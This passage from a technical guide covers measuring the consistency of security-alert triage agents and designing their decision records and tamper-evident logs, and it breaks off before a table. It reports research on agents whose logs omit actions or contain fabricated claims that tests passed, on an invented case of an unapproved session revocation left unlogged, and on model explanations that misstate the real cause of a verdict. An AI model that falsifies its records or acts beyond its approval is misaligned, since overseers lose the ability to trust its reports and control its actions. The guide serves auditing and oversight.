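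The agent succeeds in 470 of 500 runs, or 94%, so its miss rate is 6%.

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs on the same case differ. If the agent escalates a case in s of K runs, the disagreement for that case is

2s(K − s) / (K(K − 1))

Five runs make ten pairs. When four runs escalate a case and one closes it, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the disagreement rate for that case is 40%. The average over all 100 cases is 9%. The same calculation works for actions, since each pair of runs either matches or doesn't.

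A simpler statistic is the share of cases on which any run differed, which is 20% here. But that share can rise and never fall as the team adds runs, so a result from five runs isn't comparable with one from three. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting pairwise disagreement for this reason.

The second measure, pass^k, is the share of cases on which all k runs succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In the example, pass^5 is 80%. It would be 0.94⁵, or 73%, if failures were spread evenly and independently over the cases, but they all fall on the same 20 cases. The difference was larger on τ-bench. According to Mehta, GPT-4o completed 60% of its tasks in single attempts and 25% in all eight attempts. With independent failures, the second figure would have been less than 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some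 tasks and poor on others.

The agent handles each live alert once, so the 6% miss rate gives the expected weekly errors, about 1.2 missed attacks out of 20. A pass^5 of 80% does not mean that the agent misses 20% of attacks in use. pass^k is more informative when one failure in many attempts is unacceptable. For example, the agent must never revoke sessions for an account outside the alert, so that rule should hold in every run of every case.

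Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all cases. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each case, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs on every case. The example scores 0.856. An earlier preprint stated the formula incorrectly, but the 2026 conference version has it right.

For verdicts with two options, outcome consistency and pairwise disagreement contain the same information. If D is the average disagreement, outcome consistency is 1 − 2D(K − 1)/K, which in the example is 1 − 1.6 × 0.09 = 0.856. But outcome consistency depends on K, the number of runs per case. An agent that chose its verdicts by tossing a coin would score about 0.5 with two runs per case and 0.2 with five. Its pairwise disagreement would average 50% with any number of runs, which makes pairwise disagreement easier to compare between tests.

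For tool order, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's list of tools into another's. This number is the edit distance. The similarity of two runs is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer list)

averaged over all pairs of runs on a case. Suppose one run checks sign-in history, the VPN list, the mailbox and the device record. A second run skips the VPN list, so the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75. A third run makes all four checks but swaps the VPN list and the mailbox. The edit distance is now 2 and the similarity only 0.5, even though this run collected everything the first one did and the second did not. A team should not set a pass mark on this measure alone.

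### How much the extra runs reveal

Five hundred runs on 100 cases are less informative than 500 runs on 500 different cases, because two runs on the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this tendency is.

If runs on one case were as unrelated as runs on different cases, each would have a 6% chance of a miss and two of them would disagree 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11.3% of the time. They actually disagree 9% of the time. The correlation is

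ρ = 1 − 0.09/0.113 ≈ 0.2

For n cases with K runs each, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly

nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ at about 0.2, the 500 runs provide about as much information as 275 independent runs, so the 95% range for the miss rate is about 3% to 9%. Treating all 500 runs as independent would give a range of 4% to 8%, which is too narrow. Either way, the agent doesn't meet the requirement for closing alerts unreviewed, because the top of the range exceeds 3%.

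Each additional run on the same cases adds less information. As K grows, the formula approaches n/ρ, so no number of runs on these 100 attacks would provide more information than about 500 independent runs. New attack cases, when the team can get them, are a better way to estimate the miss rate precisely, but reruns are useful for finding which cases the agent handles unreliably.

### How consistent agents are in published tests

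The example's 9% disagreement would be a fairly good result for an agent doing complex work. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) includes two runs each of three models on software-repair tasks. Depending on the model, 12% to 20% of the tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other.

In the broadest comparison, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models and improved little over two years, although accuracy rose steadily. Agents chose similar kinds of tools from run to run but used them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because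 larger models can solve a task in more ways. A SOC therefore can't assume that moving to a more capable model will make its agent more repeatable.

The same study tested tool faults and stated confidence. Most models scored almost as well with faults as without, but the test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault and retries each up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time, so only about 2% of calls end in a fault that reaches the agent. Nine in ten of these faults are explicit errors such as timeouts, so the good scores provide little evidence of how models handle failures that return no error.

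The researchers had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Average confidence is closer to the average success rate in recent models than in earlier ones. On GAIA, however, the ratings have not become better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and a SOC would need them to do this in order to send doubtful verdicts to an analyst.

This study used one agent design per benchmark, and neither benchmark involves security. It also compares runs only by success or failure, whereas a SOC also needs to know whether the agent's actions agree. Bellibatlu and colleagues studied actions in a simulated hospital, where agents could record observations, request referrals and order drugs. They ran 50 tasks five times each with two models at two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The most variable combination was Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7. It placed an order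 at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28, a medical code, recorded value or dose differed between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing score, so the scores alone would have made the agent look stable.

Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.7 increased pairwise disagreement about orders from 33% to 78% for Llama and from 8% to 29% for the other model, Qwen3-4B.

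These rates are weak evidence about the models that security products use, because both models were small and the researchers compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. The study found agents failing in different ways, but no task that succeeded in all five runs had a real change in what the agent ordered. For a SOC, the important finding is that an agent can reach the same verdict in every run while taking different actions. For example, it could escalate the clerk's alert in all five runs but revoke sessions in only three.

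Few repeated-run results on security alerts appear to exist. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times, partly to measure how much the verdict varies on identical input. Their agent could choose up to four prepared queries, write one of its own and search text logs for keywords. It then called the activity malicious, benign or uncertain, or went back for a second and final round. The researchers report that this procedure gave significantly more accurate verdicts than the same models gave without it. But the logs covered only two half-hour periods on one web server, one during an attack and one without. The researchers also invented the alert, which read "Suspicious behaviour". A hundred runs can show very precisely how an agent treats these two cases, but a SOC will have to measure for itself how often verdicts would vary between runs across a year of sign-in alerts.

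### Whether different arguments matter

Yagubyan's study suggests that some variation is harmless. Six models each did 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times, which produced 1,140 recorded runs. Tool order was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87. The arguments that agents passed to the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan calculated this by dividing the number of arguments that two matching tool calls shared by the number that appeared in either call.

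Similarity in tool order across repeated runs predicted success. Agents completed 90% of runs correctly when the similarity was at least 0.90, and 61% when it was lower. Agreement between tool arguments had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

Part of the first result comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every required tool, so skipping one made a run both incorrect and different from the others. The second result is plausible for office work, where looking up "alice" instead of "Alice" finds the same person, but none of the tasks required an agent to search logs for something an intruder had tried to hide. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, and every run used temperature 1.

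Small differences matter much more in log searches. Suppose the person who signed in from Warsaw had tried passwords against six other employees' accounts three nights earlier, from the same address. One run searches for that address over the past seven days, with a limit of 100 rows, and finds the attempts. A second run searches only one day, with the same limit, and finds just the clerk's sign-in, which looks like someone using a VPN. A third searches seven days with a limit of 500 rows and finds the same attempts as the first. By Yagubyan's measure, the second and third runs are equally similar to the first, because each shares two settings with it out of four distinct settings across the two runs. Yet only the second run might dismiss a real attack.

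A SOC team should therefore compare the account, the log source and the time window separately instead of averaging over all arguments. For each attack in the test set, an analyst can note the narrowest search that would return the decisive record, and the team can count the runs whose searches covered at least that much. If every run did, other differences between the queries are probably harmless.

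Clearer instructions should reduce the harmful kind of variation. In Yagubyan's tests, agreement between arguments was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on vague ones such as "What should I focus on this week?" Differences between models in this kind of agreement were not statistically significant. An instruction to "check recent activity" allows the time window to vary between runs, while "search the seven days before the alert" fixes it. However, every run would then miss an attack that happened eight days before the alert.

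When runs diverge, they tend to do so early. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences occurred within the first two steps, and in the clinical study the runs often diverged at the agent's first turn. Comparing the first queries is therefore a good first step for an engineer trying to explain a changed verdict.

### Agents that are consistently wrong

Teams should test an agent against correct answers before accepting it, even if its runs agree, because it can make the same mistakes every time. An agent that closes every alert is perfectly repeatable but misses every attack. An agent that escalates the same 94 of the 100 attacks in every run and closes the other 6 has the same 6% miss rate as in the example, but its pairwise disagreement is zero and its outcome consistency is 1.

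Agreement between runs is some evidence that an answer is correct. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages, for 8,000 runs in total. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both errors and variation, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the link disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Even so, disagreement between runs predicted wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence, which was hardly better than guessing.

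A SOC can use this in live work by running the agent three times on each alert and closing the alert only if all three runs agree to close it. In the 100-case example, if the observed success rates are the true ones, this rule would cut the miss rate from 6% to about 1.2%. Taking the majority verdict of several runs, one of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested on alerts, would help much less here, because most runs usually get the five worst cases wrong. Mehta also found that majority voting helped less, raising accuracy by at most two percentage points, while answering only when three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models and by about one point for the fourth.

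The rule triples the cost of each investigation and escalates more harmless alerts. If a single run escalates 10% of them, requiring three matching closures would escalate between 10% and 27%, depending on how much the runs vary. At 27%, analysts would receive about 540 needless escalations a week instead of 198.

It also doesn't help with consistent errors. In Mehta's tests, models were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most repeatable model, and 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B, the least repeatable, so reruns expose a smaller share of mistakes in more repeatable agents.

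Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks is easier to manage than one which fails unpredictably, because its owners can find the faults and guard against them. In a SOC, that holds only if the owners find those tasks before attackers do. An intruder who discovers a kind of sign-in whose alerts the agent always closes can use it repeatedly, but couldn't rely on the same method against an erratic agent.

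## What the decision record and action log should contain

When two runs on the same alert reach different verdicts, an engineer can find where they diverged only if each run recorded its queries and their results. Analysts need the same information when they reopen a live case months later, because the evidence, and perhaps the model, will have changed by then.

In addition to the decision record, a team needs an action log that lists the changes the agent requested in other systems and their results. The team can keep the record and the log in separate systems as long as both include the same case and run identifiers.

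### From a reviewer's questions to fields

Agent software logs whatever its developers found useful for debugging, which may leave out what a reviewer needs. It is safer to choose the fields based on the questions a reviewer will ask.

| Reviewer's question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Which case and which attempt is this? | Case, alert and run identifiers; start and end in universal time |
| Which agent made the decision? | Versions of the model, prompt, policy and connectors; settings such as temperature |
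| What did it see at the start? | The full text of the alert, ticket notes and anything the agent remembered from earlier cases |
| What did it search for? | Each query's connector, arguments, time window and row limit |
| What came back? | Status, result count, time of the newest record, copies of the decisive records |
| What did it conclude, and from which evidence? | Verdict, the results that support it, alternatives, gaps left open |
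| Under whose authority did it act? | Account and permission used, policy clause, human approval or override |
| Did the action take effect? | Action and target; times of request, acceptance and confirmation |

The policy is the written rules on what the agent may do. The version fields also let a team trace the effects of a fault. For example, if one release of the SIEM connector turns out to drop rows, the team can search for every closure that relied on that release.

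A model can describe checks it never made, so the software around it should write most of these fields as each event happens. The model needs to supply only the verdict, the evidence it cites, the alternatives it considered and any known gaps. If the model has to cite queries by number, the software can reject a citation to a query that never ran.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, checked which controls were clearly described in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty described how the agent reaches its tools, and 37 described monitoring traces. Only 6 described where a person or rule could stop an action, 4 described whether an independent party checked the result, and 2 described how to recover from a mistake. The sample favoured technically detailed documents, and a product may have controls that its documents omit. A SOC that buys an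 agent should still expect to ask the supplier about approval and confirmation fields.

### "Found nothing", "failed" and "incomplete"

Agents tend to treat an empty result as a reason to close an alert, even when data was missing. The record therefore needs separate statuses for searches that returned all the matching records ("complete"), found nothing, failed or were incomplete.

| Status | Meaning | Example from the clerk's alert |
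|---|---|---|
| Found nothing | The query covered all the data it should have and matched no records | The company's VPN list does not contain the Warsaw address |
| Failed | The connector gave no usable answer | The endpoint tool timed out |
| Incomplete | The connector searched or returned only part of the data | The SIEM has mailbox logs only up to 09:39 |

A failed query should have a blank result count, since a zero would look like a search that found nothing. The connector software can set the status by fixed rules. It marks a result incomplete if the newest record in the log is older than the end of the time window, if the number of rows equals the row limit, or if only some of the SOC's sources responded, such as 10 of 12 directory servers. Some failures that produce no error will pass all three checks, so the team has to test for them separately.

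The action log should give each action its own status. An identity service may accept a request to revoke sessions but carry it out a minute later, or leave an application accessible until its current access token expires. The log should therefore use "accepted" when the service has taken the request and "confirmed" only when a later query has found the change in place. If the request times out, the status should be "unknown" until someone checks.

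### A full record of a revoked session

This version of the invented case takes place on 10 February 2026, and all times are in universal time. The SOC's policy requires an analyst's approval before the agent revokes a session.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and run | Case 4471, alert 88213, run 1; 09:53:05 to 10:01:40 |
| Versions | Model release of 12 January 2026, temperature 0.5; prompt 14; policy 6; connectors: identity 3.2, SIEM 5.1, endpoint 2.0, VPN list 1.4 |
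| Seen at the start | Alert text: sign-ins from Leeds at 08:40 and Warsaw at 09:40, the second on a new device. No ticket notes, no memory of earlier cases |
| Query 1 | Identity service: sign-ins by the clerk's account, 11 January 09:53 to 10 February 09:53, limit 500. Complete, 64 rows |
| Query 2 | VPN list of 10 February: Warsaw address. Found nothing, 0 rows |
| Query 3 | SIEM: sign-ins to any account from the Warsaw address, 3 February 09:53 to 10 February 09:53, limit 500. Complete, 7 rows |
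| Query 4 | SIEM: changes to the clerk's mailbox, 09:40 to 09:54, limit 500. Incomplete, 0 rows; newest mailbox record 09:39 |
| Query 5 | Endpoint tool: current owner of the new device. Failed, two timeouts of 30 seconds; no count |
| Verdict | Escalate, 09:55:20 |
| Evidence cited | Query 1: no earlier use of the Warsaw address. Query 3: failed sign-ins to six other accounts on 7 February, 02:10 to 02:14. Copies saved |
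| Alternatives | Company VPN: query 2 counts against it. A commercial VPN that the clerk and an attacker both used: still possible |
| Gaps | Mailbox activity after 09:39; owner of the device |
| Authority | Agent's service account; permission to revoke sessions for accounts named in the alert; policy clause 4, analyst approval required |
| Human decision | Analyst 07 opened queries 1 and 3 and approved the revocation at 09:58:10. No override |
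| Action requested | Revoke all sessions of the clerk's account, 09:58:12 |
| Action accepted | 09:58:13, identity service request R-20918 |
| Action confirmed | 10:01:30, new query to the identity service: no active sessions, down from two |

The entry for query 4 gives the analyst a reason to repeat the mailbox search once the logs arrive. Suppose the analyst repeats it at 10:10 and finds a rule, created at 09:46, that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. Revoking sessions does not delete a forwarding rule, so without the second search the intruder would have kept receiving the clerk's mail. The analyst should add the new result as a linked entry and leave the original record unchanged, because a later reviewer needs to know what information the agent had at 09:55.

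### A poor record of the same case

Many agents would instead leave a note like this:

> Impossible travel alert for accounts clerk. Reviewed sign-in history, VPN use and mailbox activity. No suspicious mailbox changes found. Multiple indicators suggest account compromise (confidence 95%). Sessions revoked. Resolved.

The verdict and action match those in the full record, and the note reads well. But a reviewer can't establish any of the following from it:

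- **Whether the agent saw the mailbox logs.** "No suspicious mailbox changes found" presents an incomplete search as a clean result, so nobody has a reason to look again and find the forwarding rule.
- **What the indicators were.** The intruder also tried six other accounts, whose owners may need new passwords, and the note does not identify them.
- **Whether the revocation worked.** An agent could write "Sessions revoked" after a request that the identity service rejected, or one that named a different account.
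- **Who allowed it.** The note names no approver, permission or policy clause.
- **Which other cases share the fault.** Without version numbers, the team can't find other alerts that the same prompt or connector handled.

### Two published schemas

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes the Decision Event Schema, a standard format for recording one automated decision. It has six groups of fields:

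- **Decision context:** what triggered the decision, and each input with its source and version.
- **Decision logic:** the rules or model involved, the output and, where available, the alternatives.
- **Decision boundary:** the other systems that fed into the decision or will use it.
- **Quality indicators:** confidence, risk level, and how complete and how old the data was.
- **Human override:** who changed the output, from what to what, when and why.
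- **Temporal metadata:** the time, a sequence number and codes that make later changes detectable.

The schema requires only ten fields in every record: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the type of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, the sequence number, the integrity codes and the level of detail. A record of the clerk's case could fill all ten, with "escalate" as the output, and still omit the five queries, so a SOC that adopts the schema has to make more of its fields compulsory.

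The override group is the most useful part for a SOC. When a person overrides an automated decision, the record must contain the original output, the replacement, the time, the person and the reason. An optional field records the time between the system's output and the person's decision, and Solozobov notes that very short intervals may indicate rubber-stamping.

The schema suits systems that combine predictive models with fixed rules, such as fraud detection, and its stated scope excludes generative systems with open-ended output. A SOC agent's verdict is the kind of discrete decision the schema covers, but the investigation before it is open-ended. A later paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), rates how many of the six groups different systems fill without extra logging. Rule engines fill five, and systems of several cooperating language-model agents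 fill none. These ratings are one researcher's judgement and leave out simpler single agents like the one in the example. A single agent with one approval step can log overrides easily. Solozobov also points out that a trace shows what data a system received but not whether it was correct, and better logging doesn't remove this limit.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses on actions. In its design, a policy engine called the reasoning plane decides whether an agent may take a proposed action, and four enforcement planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out that decision. Each decision produces an evidence record with six parts: the chain of people and agents who delegated the authority, the policy engine's decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each enforcement plane on whether it carried out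 its part of the decision, identifiers that link related records, and a cryptographic seal.

The delegation chain matters because an agent's own account rarely shows the full limits on its authority. If K₀ is the set of things the first person in the chain may do and Kₙ is the set for the last agent, the agent may do only what everyone in the chain may do:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose a SOC manager may sign out any employee except a director, and lets the agent sign out any account named in an alert. If an alert names a clerk and a director, the agent may sign out the clerk but not the director, because the manager can't. Someone reading a log that named only the agent's service account would not see that exception.

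| Reviewer's question | Decision Event Schema | Five-plane evidence record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see and search for? | Inputs with source and version; no dedicated field for query arguments | Resources touched, with a policy decision for each retrieval |
| What did it conclude, and why? | Output, confidence, alternatives | Only the policy engine's decision and the clauses behind it |
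| Under whose authority? | Policy version, human override | Full delegation chain and policy clauses |
| Did the action take effect? | No dedicated field | Report from each enforcement plane |

A SOC needs parts of both. Tallam's record would show why the policy allowed the agent to revoke the clerk's sessions, but not why the agent thought the account was compromised. It also distinguishes "this record is missing" from "no action occurred", which matters when someone checks whether a set of records is complete. Tallam tested the design on a thousand synthetic workflows, without a live agent, and a reconstruction from partial records never ruled out an action that had taken place.

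### OpenTelemetry and OCSF

A team that stores its records in widely used formats can search them with its existing tools. Two open projects are relevant, and their support for AI agents is still changing.

OpenTelemetry standardises how software reports its activity, dividing it into spans that each cover one operation, such as a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define field names for the agent's version, the temperature, the data source and the type of error. They also have separate fields for the model that the agent requested and the model that answered, which helps a team notice when a supplier has switched versions. Recording prompts and message contents is optional, and a SOC that leaves it off may know that a call took place but not what the model read. Solozobov adds that OpenTelemetry covers what happened in a system but not the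 reasons for a decision or the alternatives.

The agent conventions still have "Development" status, so names can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name would miss newer records. Release 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The project has since moved this work to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page. TrueFoundry, another vendor, still described the conventions as in development in August 2026. A SOC can use the conventions now if it stores their version with each record.

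The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared vocabulary for security events. According to documentation from Tenzir, a security-data company, it has a dictionary of attributes, which it groups into event classes, and it sorts those classes into categories such as network activity. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party rendering of the unfinished version 1.9.0-dev, lists a profile with extra attributes for model operations, retrieval systems and agents.

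OCSF itself is better established. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that OCSF joined the Linux Foundation in November 2024. In December 2025, member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, supported its ratification as an international standard by June 2026. OCSF suits the action log because analysts can then search the agent's session revocations alongside other security events. OpenTelemetry is better suited to recording the steps inside a run. With either one, the SOC still needs its own fields for cited evidence, alternatives and gaps.

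### What the agent's written reasoning can show

None of these formats records how a language model turned its inputs into a verdict. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and Google recommends logging it where feasible, along with inputs, tool calls, arguments and outputs. The most useful parts of the reasoning show how the agent divided up the task, which plans it dropped and how each result changed its next step. If the agent wrote that the clerk's sign-ins were two hours apart, an engineer can see that it misread a time zone.

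But the agent's explanation doesn't prove what caused its verdict. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates other text, without checking it against the computation that produced the verdict. Suppose a colleague had added "looks compromised" to the clerk's ticket. The agent might escalate because of that note and then cite the six failed sign-ins. Its explanation would be sound, and every record it cited would exist, but a reviewer could not tell from the text whether the agent would have escalated without the note. To find out, the reviewer would have to remove the note and run the case again. Some suppliers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit further details.

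Solozobov describes Faramesh, a control system for agents, which deliberately leaves their reasoning out of its records and stores only the action, the policy version, the state of the system and the outcome. This makes the records easier to verify but less useful to engineers looking for faults. A SOC can get most of both benefits by storing the reasoning in a separate field, labelled as the agent's explanation, and never accepting it as evidence for a verdict.

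### Sensitive data, cost and retention

A full decision record contains personal data, such as the clerk's location, devices and perhaps email subject lines. An intruder who read it would also learn what the SOC can and can't detect. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action and source record. In the example, an analyst would see the queries and results, while the clerk might see only that the SOC ended the sessions, when it did so, and whom to contact.

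Solozobov suggests storing personal data as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the original data. A reviewer can use a hash to check that two values match but can't read the original from it. That is a problem in a SOC, where the reviewer of the clerk's case needs to know which six accounts the intruder tried. Plain hashes also protect short values poorly. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet format, so someone with the records could hash every one and look for matches. Encryption works better where an authorised reviewer needs to read the data. If the SOC uses a separate key for each person, it can make one person's data unreadable by destroying that key, without affecting the rest of the record.

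Storage costs little at the example agent's scale. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a lightweight record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. At 20 kilobytes each, 2,000 alerts a week would produce about 2 gigabytes of records a year. Even if the model's messages and complete query results took 2 megabytes per alert, the total would be about 208 gigabytes a year.

Alerts that a SOC agent closes should get the same full record as those it escalates. Solozobov proposes keeping full records only for high-stakes or unusual decisions, to save space in very fast systems. This would be a bad rule for a SOC agent because the agent would rate most of the alerts it closes as low risk, including the attacks it misses. The cases that most need review would then have the least detailed records.

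The retention period should depend on how late the SOC might discover an intrusion, within the limits of data-protection law. If the SIEM deletes logs after 90 days and the team keeps decision records for a year, reviewers won't be able to retrieve the rows behind a citation to "query 3" for most of that year, so the record needs its own copies of the decisive rows.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

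Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market, and by the organisation that uses it. The article doesn't prescribe a general list of fields. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months. The term "tamper-resistant", which Solozobov uses to describe the logs required by these duties, does not appear in the articles.

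These duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not taken effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

These rules may never apply to a SOC agent. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety components of critical infrastructure. It doesn't list the triage of security alerts, and recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. But the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Annex III also includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, so an agent intended to triage the clerk's sign-ins and assess their conduct at work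 could qualify as high-risk.

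## Checking that the records are complete and true

A decision record can have every field filled in and still mislead. Auditors distinguish three properties: integrity (nobody has altered the entries), completeness (no entry is missing) and accuracy (the entries describe what happened). A supplier that advertises "tamper-proof" logs is promising only integrity. In the clerk's case, the record would lack integrity if a colleague later changed the mailbox search from "incomplete" to "complete". It would lack completeness if a second session revocation had no entry, and accuracy if the software recorded a confirmation that the identity service never sent.

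### How a hash chain works

Altering a single character of a text changes the short code that a hash function, H, calculates from it. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry's text joined to the previous entry's code. For three entries:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
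|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox search: incomplete, 0 rows | none | 4f2 |
| 2 | Analyst 07 approves revoking the clerk's sessions | 4f2 | b81 |
| 3 | Identity service confirms: no active sessions | b81 | 09d |

Suppose someone changes "incomplete" to "complete" in entry 1. A checker who recalculates that entry's code gets e6a, which doesn't match the stored 4f2. If the editor replaces 4f2 with e6a, entry 2's code no longer matches, because it depends on 4f2. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every later code, and the chain then ends in something other than 09d. The SOC will notice if it saved 09d somewhere the editor can't reach, but otherwise the rewritten chain passes every check.

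The last entry in a hash chain is a weak point because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected every edit except the one to the final event.

Suppose that at 09:59 the agent also revoked the sessions of the clerk's manager, but the software wrote no entry for this. The chain still contains the same three entries, so its codes are still 4f2, b81 and 09d, and they all verify. The chain would also verify if entry 3 had been false when the software wrote it.

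### False records with valid chains

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on falsified agent logs from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A hash chain over the agent's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, but comparing that log with an outside one exposed all 28. The researchers added the hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The outside log came from separate software that recorded all the traffic between aider and the model.

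The score of 0 against 28 is less impressive than it looks, because a hash chain can't detect text that was false from the start and so was bound to score zero. Dai and colleagues also describe this as the easiest of their tests for the outside log. For a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before starting 84 new runs. The outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

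The same study found an accidental omission that may worry a SOC more. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. It did the same with some calls whose arguments it rejected. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, which still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, using a language model to read the source code, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software.

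Zhao and colleagues explain why better protection of the agent's log can't solve this. In one version of a morning, the agent revokes only the clerk's sessions, with an analyst's approval. In a second version, it also revokes the manager's sessions without approval and leaves no entry. The claim "an analyst approved every revocation" is true only in the first version, but the agent's log is identical in both. Its hash codes and signatures are identical too, because the software calculates them from the same entries, so no one can tell from the log whether the claim is true.

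The proof assumes that outside logs are accurate and that the agent's own records may omit actions but never contain invented ones. The *Hearsay* experiment shows that software can both omit and invent actions, so a SOC also needs to check for invented entries.

Such a claim is therefore much easier to disprove than to support. A single unapproved revocation in a reliable outside log disproves it, provided the approval log is complete. Supporting it requires a record that would have captured every revocation. If the necessary records are missing, the right verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues therefore want the claim written out before anyone opens a log, with the policy version, the period, the records and their writers, and the decision rule. For the example agent, it might read: "For every session revocation by the agent's service account from 9 to 15 February 2026, the approval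 system holds an earlier approval that names the account, as policy 6 requires." Their own worked case is invented, and they haven't tested the method on a real deployment.

### What signed logs prove and when a team needs them

A digital signature goes further than a hash chain. The software signs each entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check, without relying on the system that produced the log, that the holder of the secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs in four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed.

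This protection is valuable in a SOC because an intruder who reaches the agent's server has a reason to rewrite its log. If the server regularly sends its latest hash code to a system the intruder can't alter, the team can still verify everything written before the break-in. The team can't trust later entries, even those with valid signatures, because the intruder may have the signing key. A protected log also stops the SOC's own staff from secretly filling a gap after someone has found it.

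Signatures matter most when the person checking the log doesn't trust the people who run it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log can reveal tampering, but if the organisation under examination operates it, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest different protection for different situations:

- **Internal audits:** a hash chain on storage that allows writing but not rewriting is enough.
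- **Two organisations with an agreed auditor:** an outside timestamping service or a shared public log may be the cheapest and simplest choice.
- **Organisations that can't agree on an intermediary:** publishing hash codes on a public blockchain is worth considering.

A SOC that investigates its own company's alerts usually needs only the internal arrangement. A security company that closes alerts for customers should sign its logs and have an outside service timestamp them, because a customer may dispute a closure.

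This takes little computing time or storage. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, the full Agent Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. If the example agent recorded ten events per alert, it would use about one second of computing and 10 megabytes a week. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a tool that signs its records, but this includes checking each tool call against a policy before it runs. Both delays are tiny compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

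Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness, because it misses any action that bypasses it. Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes having components outside the agent number the events on each channel, so that a missing entry 18 leaves a gap between 17 and 19. But an action on an unmonitored channel gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

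### Reconciling the action log with outside logs

To test completeness, the team compares the agent's action log with a log that the agent doesn't write. For session revocations, the obvious choice is the identity service's own audit log. Suppose the two logs for 9 to 15 February give these counts:

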